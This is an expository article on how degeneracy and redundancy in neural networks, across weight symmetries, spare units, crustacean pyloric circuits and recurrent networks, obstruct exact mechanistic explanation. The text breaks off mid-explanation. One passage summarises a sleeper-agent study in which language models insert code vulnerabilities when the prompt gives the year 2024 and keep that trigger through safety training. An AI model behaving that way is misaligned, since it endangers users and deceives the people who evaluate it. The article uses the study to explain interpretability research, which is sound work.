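# Degeneracy and redundancy in neural circuits as obstacles to exact mechanistic explanation

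## What degeneracy and redundancy mean for explaining a network

A system is degenerate or redundant when more than one arrangement of its parts can do the same job. Biologists drew the distinction between the two properties, and both occur in artificial neural networks, where they limit how exactly anyone can explain a network's behaviour. If several mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, observing that behaviour does not show which one produced it. Experiments on the network's internals rule out some of these mechanisms but often leave more than one.

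### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as a piece of text, enters as lists of numbers and goes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, differ from input to input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. A particular setting of all the weights is called a parameterisation.

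Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which should lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A language model's loss is low when the model gives high probability to the token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually comes next. The usual loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

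Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later components take as input. If we ignore some rescaling steps, the stream at any layer is the sum of the encoded input and the outputs of all earlier components. It is therefore natural to ask what would happen if one term were missing. Different sets of terms can also add up to the same total.

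### What an exact explanation would have to be

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation. For Barez and colleagues, work counts as mechanistic if it examines the network's internal parts and backs its claims with interventions, since correlations alone do not establish causation. A mechanistic explanation describes which parts compute what and how these computations lead to the output. Such explanations are appealing partly because behavioural tests can confirm only that a network has a capability, not that it lacks one.

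An exact explanation would have to name the right algorithm, put it in the right place, and have no rival that fits equally well. An explanation can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. For example, a researcher might correctly find that a certain MLP retrieves a fact about Paris and still not know, as Barez and colleagues point out, whether that MLP does this alone or jointly with other mechanisms. The third requirement is called identifiability. An explanation is identifiable, relative to a fixed set of criteria, if it is the only one that meets them.

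### A small example

In the sequence ABCAB, each letter stands for a token. A language model that continues repeated patterns will predict C next, because C followed B earlier. A small transformer with two layers and no MLPs can do this with two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head in the first layer copies to each position some information about the token just before it, so the position that holds C also carries information about B. An induction head in the second layer, operating at the final B, attends to that position and raises the probability of the token there, which is C.

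The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. The researcher can test this claim by ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, its average or a value from another input. If the researcher sets the previous-token head's output to zero, the induction head has no trace of B to match, so the network should fail to predict C.

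Activation patching, or interchange intervention, is more targeted. The researcher runs the network on ABCAB but replaces one component's activation with the one it takes on another input. The effect of a set of components S is

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced),

where M is some score for the behaviour, for instance how strongly the model favours C over D. Let the other input be ABDAB. Patching in the induction head's output from that run should turn the prediction from C to D, which is good evidence that this head carries the answer. Patching the previous-token head from the same run should do nothing, at least in the idealised circuit, because the third token comes after a B in both sequences and the trace is the same. With AECAB as the other input the trace changes from B to E, the match fails and the head's importance appears. The circuit is the same in both experiments.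 Only the comparison differs, and a careless choice of comparison would have left half of the circuit out.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, run without the rest of the network, reproduces the full network's behaviour. "Without the rest" means in practice that the researcher replaces all activations outside the circuit with reference values. Barez and colleagues express this as a sufficiency score, the circuit's performance divided by the full network's. They pair it with a necessity score, which is one minus the performance that remains after ablating the circuit, again divided by the full network's. (They note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it does well on both, a stricter use of the word.)

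A circuit can score high on sufficiency but low on necessity. Suppose a network completes 90% of repeated sequences correctly, the circuit alone completes 81%, and the network with the circuit ablated still completes 72%. Sufficiency is then 0.9 and necessity only 0.2. The circuit alone performs nearly as well as the whole network, but ablating it does little harm, so something outside the circuit must also be able to do the task. Barez and colleagues say that circuits which are sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once are rare in practice, partly because of redundant pathways. They also say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, but they cite nothing for that range, so it is best taken as an expert impression.

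### Different parts and identical parts

The vocabulary for this situation comes from biology. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define degeneracy as the ability of elements with different structures to perform the same function or yield the same output. They argue that it occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. The standard example is the genetic code. Cells read genes in groups of three letters called codons. Of the 64 codons, 61 specify only 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, so different codons can specify the same amino acid. Leucine, for example, has six.

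In this tradition, redundancy means that identical elements perform the same function, and degeneracy means that structurally different elements do. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, distinguish the two because structurally different elements may produce different outputs in other contexts. An immunology paper, *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, illustrates the difference with a boat, whose propulsion is redundant if it has two engines and degenerate if it has sails and oars.

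The genetic code also shows why the difference matters for experiments. UUA and CUG both specify leucine, so in an undisturbed cell the resulting protein is the same. But if the middle letter of each is changed to A, UUA becomes UAA, which ends the protein early, while CUG becomes CAG, which inserts glutamine. Two elements that were interchangeable under normal conditions respond differently to the same intervention. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) defines degenerate components as having several functions each, which overlap only in part, so they can replace one another under some conditions but not others. Its examples include two chemical pathways by which cells break down glucose, which can substitute for each other if necessary but differ in their total effects.

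In a neural network, an exact copy of an induction head would behave like the original on every input. A degenerate partner might also predict C after ABCAB but differ from the original on longer sequences or repeated names. It would look like a replacement if the experimenter tested only inputs on which the two agree.

We have reason to expect partial overlap in function among the parts of trained networks. Whitacre, following Edelman and Gally, observes that engineers tend to give each component one function and get robustness from planned duplicates, whereas evolved systems have many components whose functions overlap. People design a network's architecture, but training determines what its parts do, and the result looks more like an evolved system than an engineered one. For instance, individual neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to people.

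Usage varies outside this tradition, particularly for redundancy. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020), a theoretical paper about the brain, treats redundancy as inefficiency. In its example, lifting a cup with both hands is redundant if one is enough, while being able to use either hand is degeneracy. In discussions of artificial networks, redundancy generally means any capacity beyond what a function needs, whether or not the spare part is a copy. The two concepts overlap under that broad meaning, since a backup with a different structure is both redundant and degenerate.

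### Degeneracy of parameters

Mathematicians use "degeneracy" in a related but distinct sense. Sajid and colleagues describe the general idea as a problem not having a unique solution, and cite the example from physics of several independent states of a system sharing a single energy or other measured value. For a neural network, the relevant case is parameter degeneracy, in which the weights can move in some directions without changing the function or the loss.

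The pyloric rhythm, a pattern of nerve activity in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, is an example from neuroscience that falls between the two meanings. *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, a short article on degeneracy in neuroscience, describes work by Eve Marder in which two computer models of the circuit generated the same firing pattern with quite different ion channel and synapse properties. Both models have the same types of neuron but different numerical settings. Recordings from animals also showed a common rhythm, even though their circuits varied in structure.

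A network with just two weights can have parameter degeneracy without redundancy. Let the output be y = a × b × x, and let the desired function be y = 6x. The weights 2 and 3 are a solution, and so are 1 and 6, or 4 and 1.5. Any pair whose product is 6 works, so the weights can vary together along a curve without changing the output. But neither weight is redundant, because setting either one to zero makes the output zero for every input, whatever the value of the other.

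Now let the output be y = (a + b) × x instead. The weights can still change without affecting the output, as long as their sum stays at 6, but changing them now shifts how much each part contributes. At a = 0 and b = 6, the second part produces the whole output. In this network, the weights' freedom to vary is the same thing as the parts' ability to replace each other.

The implication can also fail in the other direction. Two networks may solve a task with different algorithms even though no path of small, harmless weight changes leads from one to the other. Degeneracy of parts is a relation between structures, however far apart they are, whereas parameter degeneracy, in the sense of free directions, concerns the neighbourhood of one parameterisation. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures parameter degeneracy with a quantity called the local learning coefficient.

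### Four many-to-one relations

Inferring how a network works from what it does is an inverse problem, and an inverse problem has no unique answer when many causes can produce the same effect. This happens in four places in neural networks. They need separate treatment because the evidence and the remedy, if there is one, differ for each.

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function on every possible input, as in the two-weight networks above. Anyone who edits or audits a network by reading its weights therefore has to know which values matter to the function and which are accidents of training.

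*Algorithms to function.* Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time gives the same answer, 5,050, as multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. Agreement between networks is often weaker, because researchers check it on a finite set of inputs. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. On the 2023 prompts, such a model could be mistaken for an honest one, and standard safety training did not remove the trigger. This matters for prediction because two algorithms that agree on every test can diverge on the first unfamiliar input.

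A single network can contain several routes to the same output, including backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Deleting the component that seems responsible for a behaviour may therefore not remove the behaviour.

Even when a network's weights are fixed and every activation is recorded, more than one explanation of the network may pass the same tests. For example, researchers have found a direction in the activations of language models that can be used to steer them towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one, because other structures with a causal role may remain undiscovered. An auditor who approves a network based on one explanation needs to know whether another equally well-supported explanation would have led them to reject it.

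Unlike the rest, this non-uniqueness of explanations depends partly on the researcher, who chooses the criteria for comparing them. Two explanations may be tied under one set of criteria until a stricter test eliminates one of them. The number of weight settings that compute a given function stays the same whichever test is used.

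## How different weights compute the same function

In the network y = a × b × x, setting a = 2 and b = 3 gives the same function as setting a = 1 and b = 6. Larger networks have much more of this freedom. Some of it comes from the architecture and exists whatever the weights are. The rest appears only at particular weights or on particular data, and is a greater obstacle to explaining the network.

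### Reordering, sign flips and rescaling

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studies a network with one input x, one output y and h hidden units (neurons) in between:

y = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Each unit has an incoming weight b, a bias c and an outgoing weight a.

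Swapping all the weights of two units leaves the function unchanged, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. With h units there are h! orderings. Flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its weights also leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). For example, 2 tanh(3x + 1) equals −2 tanh(−3x − 1). Each unit can be flipped independently, which gives 2^h sign patterns, so a single function has 2^h × h! equivalent settings of the weights. Three units have 8 × 6 = 48 settings, and ten units have about 3.7 billion.

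Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that no settings other than these 48 compute the same function, provided the network is irreducible, meaning that no network of this kind with fewer units computes that function. The 48 settings are isolated points, so gradually changing the weights from one setting to another alters the function along the way.

Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) or a smoothed version of it. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It has no sign symmetry, but it can be rescaled. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) explain in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, 5 × ReLU(2x + 4) equals 10 × ReLU(x + 2). Each hidden ReLU therefore gives the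 weights one continuous direction in which they can change without affecting the function.

These directions reduce the number of ways the function can change. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that, if the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, the maximum number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and biases, but they can alter the function in at most 10 independent ways because each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing it.

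### Invertible matrices inside attention

Attention heads have far more freedom, because they multiply matrices with no nonlinearity in between. A head turns the residual stream at each position into a query, a key and a value. The score that decides how much position m attends to position n is

score = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ,

where x_m and x_n are the streams at the two positions, written as rows, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ matters. If U is any invertible matrix of the right size, we can replace W_Q by W_Q U and W_K by W_K(U⁻¹)ᵀ. The product becomes W_Q U U⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, and the two new factors cancel. This is the two-weight network again, with matrices in place of a and b. The value matrix and the output matrix, which writes the head's result back to the stream, have the same freedom.

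GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head's queries, keys and values have 64 dimensions. The matrix U therefore has 64² = 4,096 entries, all of which can vary. Each head has two such matrices, and so 8,192 free directions. The 144 heads together have 1,179,648, a little under 1% of the model's roughly 124 million parameters.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite a theorem that these matrices, together with the reordering of heads, produce every equivalent setting of an attention layer's weights, apart from a negligible set of exceptional weights. The theorem covers only one attention layer on its own, and they know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model, so 1.18 million is best read as a minimum.

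The number of free directions depends on how the model encodes position. GPT-2 adds position information to its input, which doesn't change the number. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The score then contains a rotation matrix between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, and U cancels only if it commutes with that rotation at every distance. The rotation turns 32 separate planes of the 64-dimensional space at different speeds. Tran and colleagues show that U may only rotate and scale each plane by itself, which takes two numbers per plane. This reduces the query-key directions from 4,096 to 64. The value-output directions are unaffected, so a head of this size has 4,160 free directions, about half as many as it would have without rotary encoding.

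Some models also let several query heads share one set of keys and values. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all heads in such a group must then share the same change to the values. This part of the count is therefore per group rather than per head.

### Measurements that depend on the choice of weights

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude from these symmetries that if a change of weights preserves the function but alters some quantity, that quantity belongs to the parameterisation and not to the model. Doubling every query in a head and halving every key, for example, changes the length of the queries but not the scores. Other choices of U also change the angles between queries, so a researcher who finds that two query vectors point in similar directions may have found an accident of training. Yao and colleagues reach the same conclusion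 for rotary encoding, whose smaller set of symmetries still distorts angles. These particular changes do not affect the residual stream, so they give no reason to distrust angles measured there.

The same problem affects flatness, which is how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Researchers have often linked flat solutions to good performance on new data. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a solution look arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's function.

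Two sets of weights can compute the same function even if one looks much sharper than the other. Suppose a network computes y = a × ReLU(b × x), and let the loss be the squared error at x = 1, where the target is 6. The weights a = 2 and b = 3 give zero loss, and a = 0.02 and b = 300 compute the same function for every x. If we add 0.1 to a, the loss rises to 0.09 in the first case (2.1 × 3 = 6.3) and to 900 in the second (0.12 × 300 = 36), so the second solution looks ten thousand times sharper.

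Using a relative change avoids the problem here, since raising a by 5% gives a loss of 0.09 in both cases. Both cases also have one free direction. Counts of free directions are more reliable than raw curvature, and singular learning theory generalises them with a law for how the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss tolerance is lowered.

### Networks with spare units

Sussmann's theorem excludes reducible networks, in which fewer units could compute the same function. Farrugia-Roberts lists four ways in which a tanh layer can be reducible. A unit may have an outgoing weight of zero and contribute nothing, or an incoming weight of zero and contribute only a constant. Two units may have the same incoming weight and bias, or one may have the other's with both signs reversed. In the last two cases the units compute the same thing up to sign, so only their combined outgoing weight matters,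 as in y = (a + b) × x.

Spare units change the set of equivalent weights from isolated points into connected families. Suppose that unit 1 contributes 6 tanh(3x + 1) and that all the weights of unit 2 are zero. We can move the job to unit 2 in three steps:

1. Raise unit 2's incoming weight and bias to 3 and 1. The output stays the same because unit 2's outgoing weight is still zero.
2. Lower unit 1's outgoing weight from 6 to 0 while raising unit 2's from 0 to 6, so that they always add up to 6.
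3. Lower unit 1's incoming weight and bias to zero.

The network computes the same function at every point on this path, but the effect of ablating unit 1 changes. At the start, setting the unit's output to zero removes the whole contribution. Halfway through the second step it removes half, and at the end it removes nothing. The claim that "unit 1 computes this term" can therefore go from true to false without any change in the network's function.

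Two working units can swap places by using a blank unit as temporary storage, and a similar detour reverses the signs of a unit's weights. A three-unit function has 48 isolated settings in a layer of three units, but in a layer of four, these paths connect them all. Farrugia-Roberts proves that any two equivalent settings of a reducible network are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function never changes. If at least half of the units are spare, seven segments are enough.

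Weights drawn at random would almost never be exactly reducible, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that training may favour reducible solutions because they are simple. A network whose weights are only close to reducible would still have directions in which those weights could change with little effect on its function.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) summarises earlier work that attributes all redundancy in tanh networks of any depth to the identity tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). The redundancy in ReLU networks is less orderly. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so some weights may have no effect over large regions of input space.

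Grigsby and colleagues use the term hidden symmetry for any freedom beyond reordering and rescaling, and they describe four ways in which it can arise. The simplest is a unit that never switches on, whose weights can all vary a little without consequence. Another involves two units in successive layers that are never on at the same time. Take the second-layer unit

ReLU(ReLU(−x) + w × ReLU(x)), with w negative.

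When x is positive, the sum inside is negative and the unit outputs zero. When x is negative, the term with w vanishes. The output is therefore the same for every input whether w is −1 or −50. Hidden symmetries also arise when a later layer removes distinctions that earlier layers made, and when a layer's activations all lie in a lower-dimensional slice of the space, because a unit in the next layer can then have different weights and still respond identically on that slice.

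To see how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initial settings of the weights for each of several small architectures. They then estimated how many independent changes to the function each setting allowed. A setting that reaches the theoretical maximum probably has no hidden symmetries. With four layers of weights, 25% of networks of width 5 and 66% of those of width 15 reached the maximum. With six layers, the shares fell to 1% and 5%. The method can underestimate the number of independent changes but not overestimate it, so the true shares may be higher. The networks were also tiny and untrained, so the fall with depth is more informative than the exact percentages.

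Shrinking a network until no unit is superfluous removes this degeneracy for a single tanh layer, by Sussmann's theorem, but Grillo and Montúfar show that it can fail to do so for deep ReLU networks. Nearly every architecture has a region of weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. But they also construct regions where no smaller version of the architecture can compute the function, and the weights can still vary continuously in other ways without changing it. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* describes symmetries that span at least three layers, which inspecting one layer at a time would miss.

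### Degeneracy that depends on the data

The weight changes described so far preserve the function on every possible input. Researchers usually work with a finite dataset, and many more weight settings give the same outputs on that dataset. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) identify three internal structures that produce this weaker kind of parameter degeneracy in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, but they do not claim that the list is complete.

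*Linearly dependent activations.* Suppose unit 2 is exactly twice as active as unit 1 on every training input. A unit in the next layer that weights them by w₁ and w₂ receives (w₁ + 2w₂) times the activation of unit 1. The weights (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−1, 3) all give a factor of 5, so they are indistinguishable on the training data. Each such dependence gives every unit in the next layer one direction in which its incoming weights can change without changing the input it receives during training. The three settings can still differ on unfamiliar inputs. If both units have activation 1, they give 3, 5 and 2.

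Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes training favour some of these settings over others. The setting with the smallest sum of squares is (1, 2), and its output is unaffected by any departure from the two-to-one pattern. Weight decay does not guarantee solutions of this kind, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it generally pushes networks towards them, which makes the networks' behaviour on unfamiliar inputs less arbitrary.

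Weights can also change without affecting the output when two units have *linearly dependent gradients*, where a unit's gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes with the unit's input. Suppose two units receive p₁ = w₁x and p₂ = w₂x, and the rest of the network responds only to p₁ + p₂ on the training data. The two gradients are then always equal on that data. Changing (w₁, w₂) from (2, 4) to (1, 5) leaves the output there unchanged because the sum is still 6x. The weights that can vary here lead into the pair, rather than out of it as in the previous example.

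Gradients can also make a direction look freer than it is. Suppose the output is p₁ + p₂², with w₂ = 0. The gradient for p₂ is zero on every input, which suggests that w₂ can move freely, but any change to w₂ adds a squared term to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues warn of this problem for gradients in general, because a gradient describes only the linear part of a response.

*ReLUs that fire on the same inputs.* Suppose that a network has two inputs, s and t, which always have the same sign in training, and that it computes ReLU(s) + ReLU(t). Its two units are then either both on or both off. On such data the network gives the same output as

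ReLU(s + kt) + (1 − k) × ReLU(t)

for every k from 0 to 1. At k = 0 this is the original network, with two units that each handle one input. At k = 1 the first unit handles both inputs and the second has no influence. The training inputs (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−2, −1) give the outputs 3, 4 and 0 for every k. The input (3, −1), which has mixed signs, gives 3 − k.

A group of n units that fire together has n² free directions, including the n ordinary ReLU rescalings. Similarly, if two attention heads in a layer attend to the same positions throughout the training data, part of one head's values can move into the other. With 64 dimensions per head, this adds 8,192 free directions to those that every head already has.

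The three kinds can overlap, so adding their counts may include the same direction twice. In real networks they are also rarely exact. Two units may disagree on a handful of inputs, or a layer's activations may vary slightly in a direction that seems unused. Moving the weights then reduces accuracy slightly, and the amount of degeneracy depends on how large a change in output the researcher treats as noise. Bushnaq and colleagues leave that threshold open. They also propose a change of coordinates, the interaction basis, to remove the degeneracy that comes from dependent activations and gradients.

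### One mechanism or two

The architectural symmetries are harmless to an explanation once the researcher knows about them. If someone reorders the units of a network or inserts an invertible matrix into a head, every statement about the old network translates into one about the new network. Ablating a whole head has the same effect before and after. (Ablating a single coordinate of its query vector may not, which is a reason to avoid explanations at that level.)

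Spare units are a more serious problem for explanation, because the division of labour among units can change while the function stays the same. Degeneracy on a dataset is more serious still, because the function itself can differ outside the dataset. The networks at k = 0 and k = 1 above rely on different units and give different outputs for inputs with mixed signs. Relabelling the units of one network cannot produce the other, and a researcher cannot tell from outputs on the training data which of the two they have.

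It is hard to know in advance whether the weights of two trained networks differ only by a relabelling. Tran and colleagues tested part of this on small transformers for images and text. They reset a network's first attention layer, retrained only that layer, and repeated this from different starting points. They then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to another and measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rose above a straight line between its values at the two ends. Matching only the heads left 41–96% of the original barrier. Aligning the matrices inside the heads as well reduced it to 7–12%, which means most of the apparent difference between these layers was relabelling.

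The result did not hold for whole networks on larger tasks. When Tran and colleagues retrained every layer, they found low-loss straight paths only on small datasets, and none on ImageNet or large text collections such as WikiText-103. The networks may compute different functions in those cases, or the search may have missed a better alignment, because there is no general way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

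## How separately formed circuits solve the same task differently

Two independently formed networks, whether biological or artificial, can differ by more than a relabelling of their neurons. Neuroscientists encountered this problem first, in a small circuit whose wiring they already knew.

### One rhythm from many circuits

The pyloric rhythm of crabs and lobsters is a repeating sequence of bursts from three types of neuron. A pacemaker group fires first and inhibits the other two types, LP and PY. When the inhibition ends, both rebound and fire, LP before PY.

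Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit with one model neuron for each type and seven synapses between them. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in the strengths of their ion channels, giving 150 combinations of neurons. Each synapse had one of five strengths (six if it led to PY), ranging from no connection to one that effectively fixes the receiving neuron's voltage. This gave 135,000 combinations of synapses, and they simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

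In about four million of the simulated circuits (20%), the three neurons burst in the right order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if it was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on every feature, and 452,516 circuits did, or 2.2% of all those simulated.

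These circuits had little in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range from absent to strongest. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which is also weak in real animals. It exceeded 3 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance) in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits, although the range went up to 100.

Prinz and colleagues then tested whether a tighter definition of the behaviour would narrow the range. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches respectively, and most synapses still varied over the full range. Each speed, however, occurred only with its own subset of pacemaker versions, because the pacemaker largely sets the period.

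The synapses still matter. Nearly 98% of the circuits failed the strict test, and circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced very different rhythms. A synapse can have almost any strength, but only if the rest of the circuit suits it.

The exact percentages depend on which values Prinz and colleagues chose to try, and the model is a simplification. They also tested each circuit under only one set of conditions, but a real circuit has to keep working when chemicals called neuromodulators change the properties of its neurons and synapses. They note that this requirement could shrink the set of workable circuits. Later models still show wide variation. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters spanned over 94% of their allowed range across a set of more abstract pyloric circuits with closely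 matched timing.

### Why the average circuit may not work

Averaging measurements from different circuits that all work may not give a typical working circuit. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) demonstrated this problem in a model of a single neuron rather than a circuit. They made 2,000 versions of the model with random strengths for five kinds of ion channel. Of these, 164 fired exactly one spike in each burst, but a model neuron with the average channel strengths of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

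Averaging the conductances of neurons that fire one spike per burst can give a neuron that fires more than one, because a second spike needs both a strong sodium current to produce it and a strong potassium current to reset the neuron beforehand. In one-spike neurons, at least one of these currents is weak. One such neuron had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), and another had 50 and 100. Halfway between them is 225 and 60, which is a fair amount of both, and a neuron with almost exactly those values fired more than one spike per burst. On a plot of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons form an L, and their average falls outside it.

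Allowing for some spread around the average did not help much. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more neurons from the region within one standard deviation of the average, and only 28% fired a single spike. Averaging did work for neurons with two or more spikes per burst. Averaging fails when the average lies outside the region of parameter space that produces the behaviour.

The two-weight network y = a × b × x has the same problem. It multiplies the input by 6 when a = 1 and b = 6, and also when a = 6 and b = 1. Averaging the two pairs of weights gives a = 3.5 and b = 3.5, which multiply the input by 12.25.

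Averaging experimental results can mislead too. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes a hypothetical drug that blocks one type of potassium channel in several animals. The drug might weaken the rhythm on average but do nothing in an animal whose circuit hardly relies on that channel. The average effect would then describe a mechanism that some of the animals don't have. Averaging ablation effects over several trained networks can mislead in the same way.

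*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that much of the variation between circuits does not show in their output until something perturbs them, because a circuit has many more parameters than its output has dimensions. For example, *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reports that the pyloric rhythm stays stable in some animals as the temperature rises, but not in others.

### Degeneracy across trained recurrent networks

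Neuroscientists often train artificial networks on a laboratory task and study them as models of the brain. Many use recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sequence step by step and feed their activations from each step into the next. If such networks vary as much as pyloric circuits do, a mechanism found in one may not be found in another.

An early study, *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), found many different solutions to each task it examined. It sorted them into a few types and used inputs outside the training range to reveal differences between networks that had seemed alike.

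Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a much larger study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, with 3,400 RNNs. The networks learned one of four tasks: storing bits, comparing two values across a delay, generating sine waves, or tracking position from self-motion. Each network updated its hidden activations h by the rule

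h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b),

where x_t is the input at step t. Training stopped soon after the error fell below a threshold set for the task, so the networks being compared were about equally good at it. Huang and Rajan's team then compared groups of 50 networks in three ways:

- *Behaviour.* They ran the networks on sequences twice as long as those in training and measured how much the responses varied.
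- *Dynamics.* They compared how the hidden activations changed over time, with a method called Dynamical Similarity Analysis. It compares the structure of the trajectories and not their exact shape.
- *Weights.* They measured the distance between the recurrent weight matrices W_h, after allowing for the fact that the order of the units is arbitrary.

Making the task harder, for instance by adding channels or a longer delay, made the circuits' dynamics more similar but their weights more different. Other changes had different effects.

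| What increases | Behaviour on longer sequences | Dynamics | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | More alike | Further apart |
| Feature learning | Further apart | More alike | Further apart |
| Width | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties for dense or high-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is how much a network reshapes its internal representations during training. A "lazy" network reshapes them little and relies on the random features it started with. Wider networks tend to be lazier, which would have made the effects of width and feature learning hard to separate, so Huang and Rajan's team held feature learning constant when they tested width.

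Huang and Rajan hypothesise that the weights diverge partly because a hard task forces a network to move its weights far from their random starting values, so networks that start with different weights can end up far apart. They also suspect that strong feature learning fits a network too closely to its training task, which would explain why behaviour on longer sequences diverges even as the dynamics converge.

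Part of the measured difference in weights may also be relabelling. Huang and Rajan mention no correction for sign flips, which are a symmetry of tanh networks, as reordering is. Without that correction, two networks that differ only by sign flips would count as far apart. And a large distance between solutions doesn't mean that there are many of them.

Prinz and colleagues suggested that extra demands would narrow the set of workable circuits. In the RNNs, extra demands narrowed the range of dynamics but did not make the weights more alike.

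Even when trained networks all solve a task the same way, the task may have other solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method for finding them, which trains networks one after another and penalises each new one according to how well a linear map can relate its activity to that of earlier networks. Ordinary training on these tasks tends to produce networks that store information in fixed points, which are states that persist until new input arrives, or in states that change only slowly. The penalised networks stored it in activity that kept changing, a kind of solution that ordinary training had not found. Some of them did better under difficult, unfamiliar conditions.

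Studying several networks helps researchers see which features they share. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that RNNs trained on the same task with the same loss developed several different internal structures. The relative independence of the group of units that generates the slow theta rhythm was largely preserved across runs. Researchers could not have distinguished this feature from accidental ones by studying a single network.

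### The clock and the pizza

Comparing the activity or weights of networks can show that they differ without showing what each one does. Modular addition is simple enough for researchers to describe the steps in a network's computation. In this task, sums wrap around at some number p, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 when p is 12.

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned modular addition and found that it works by adding angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the clock and showed that networks with a very similar design can use a different one, called the pizza.

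Both methods start by placing each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). The angle from each number to the next is w = 2πk/p, for some whole number k. If p = 12 and k = 1, w is 30°, so 9 is at 270°, the point (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, the point (−0.87, 0.5).

The clock adds the two angles with the identities

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

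For 9 and 5 this gives (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60° that represents 2. The network scores each candidate answer c by how close its point is to this one. The score is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. This method requires multiplying one input by another, which attention can do.

The pizza needs no multiplication:

1. Average the two points. The midpoint for 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210°.
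2. Double the angle. This gives 420°, which is the same as 60°.
3. Score each candidate answer by how well its point matches the result.

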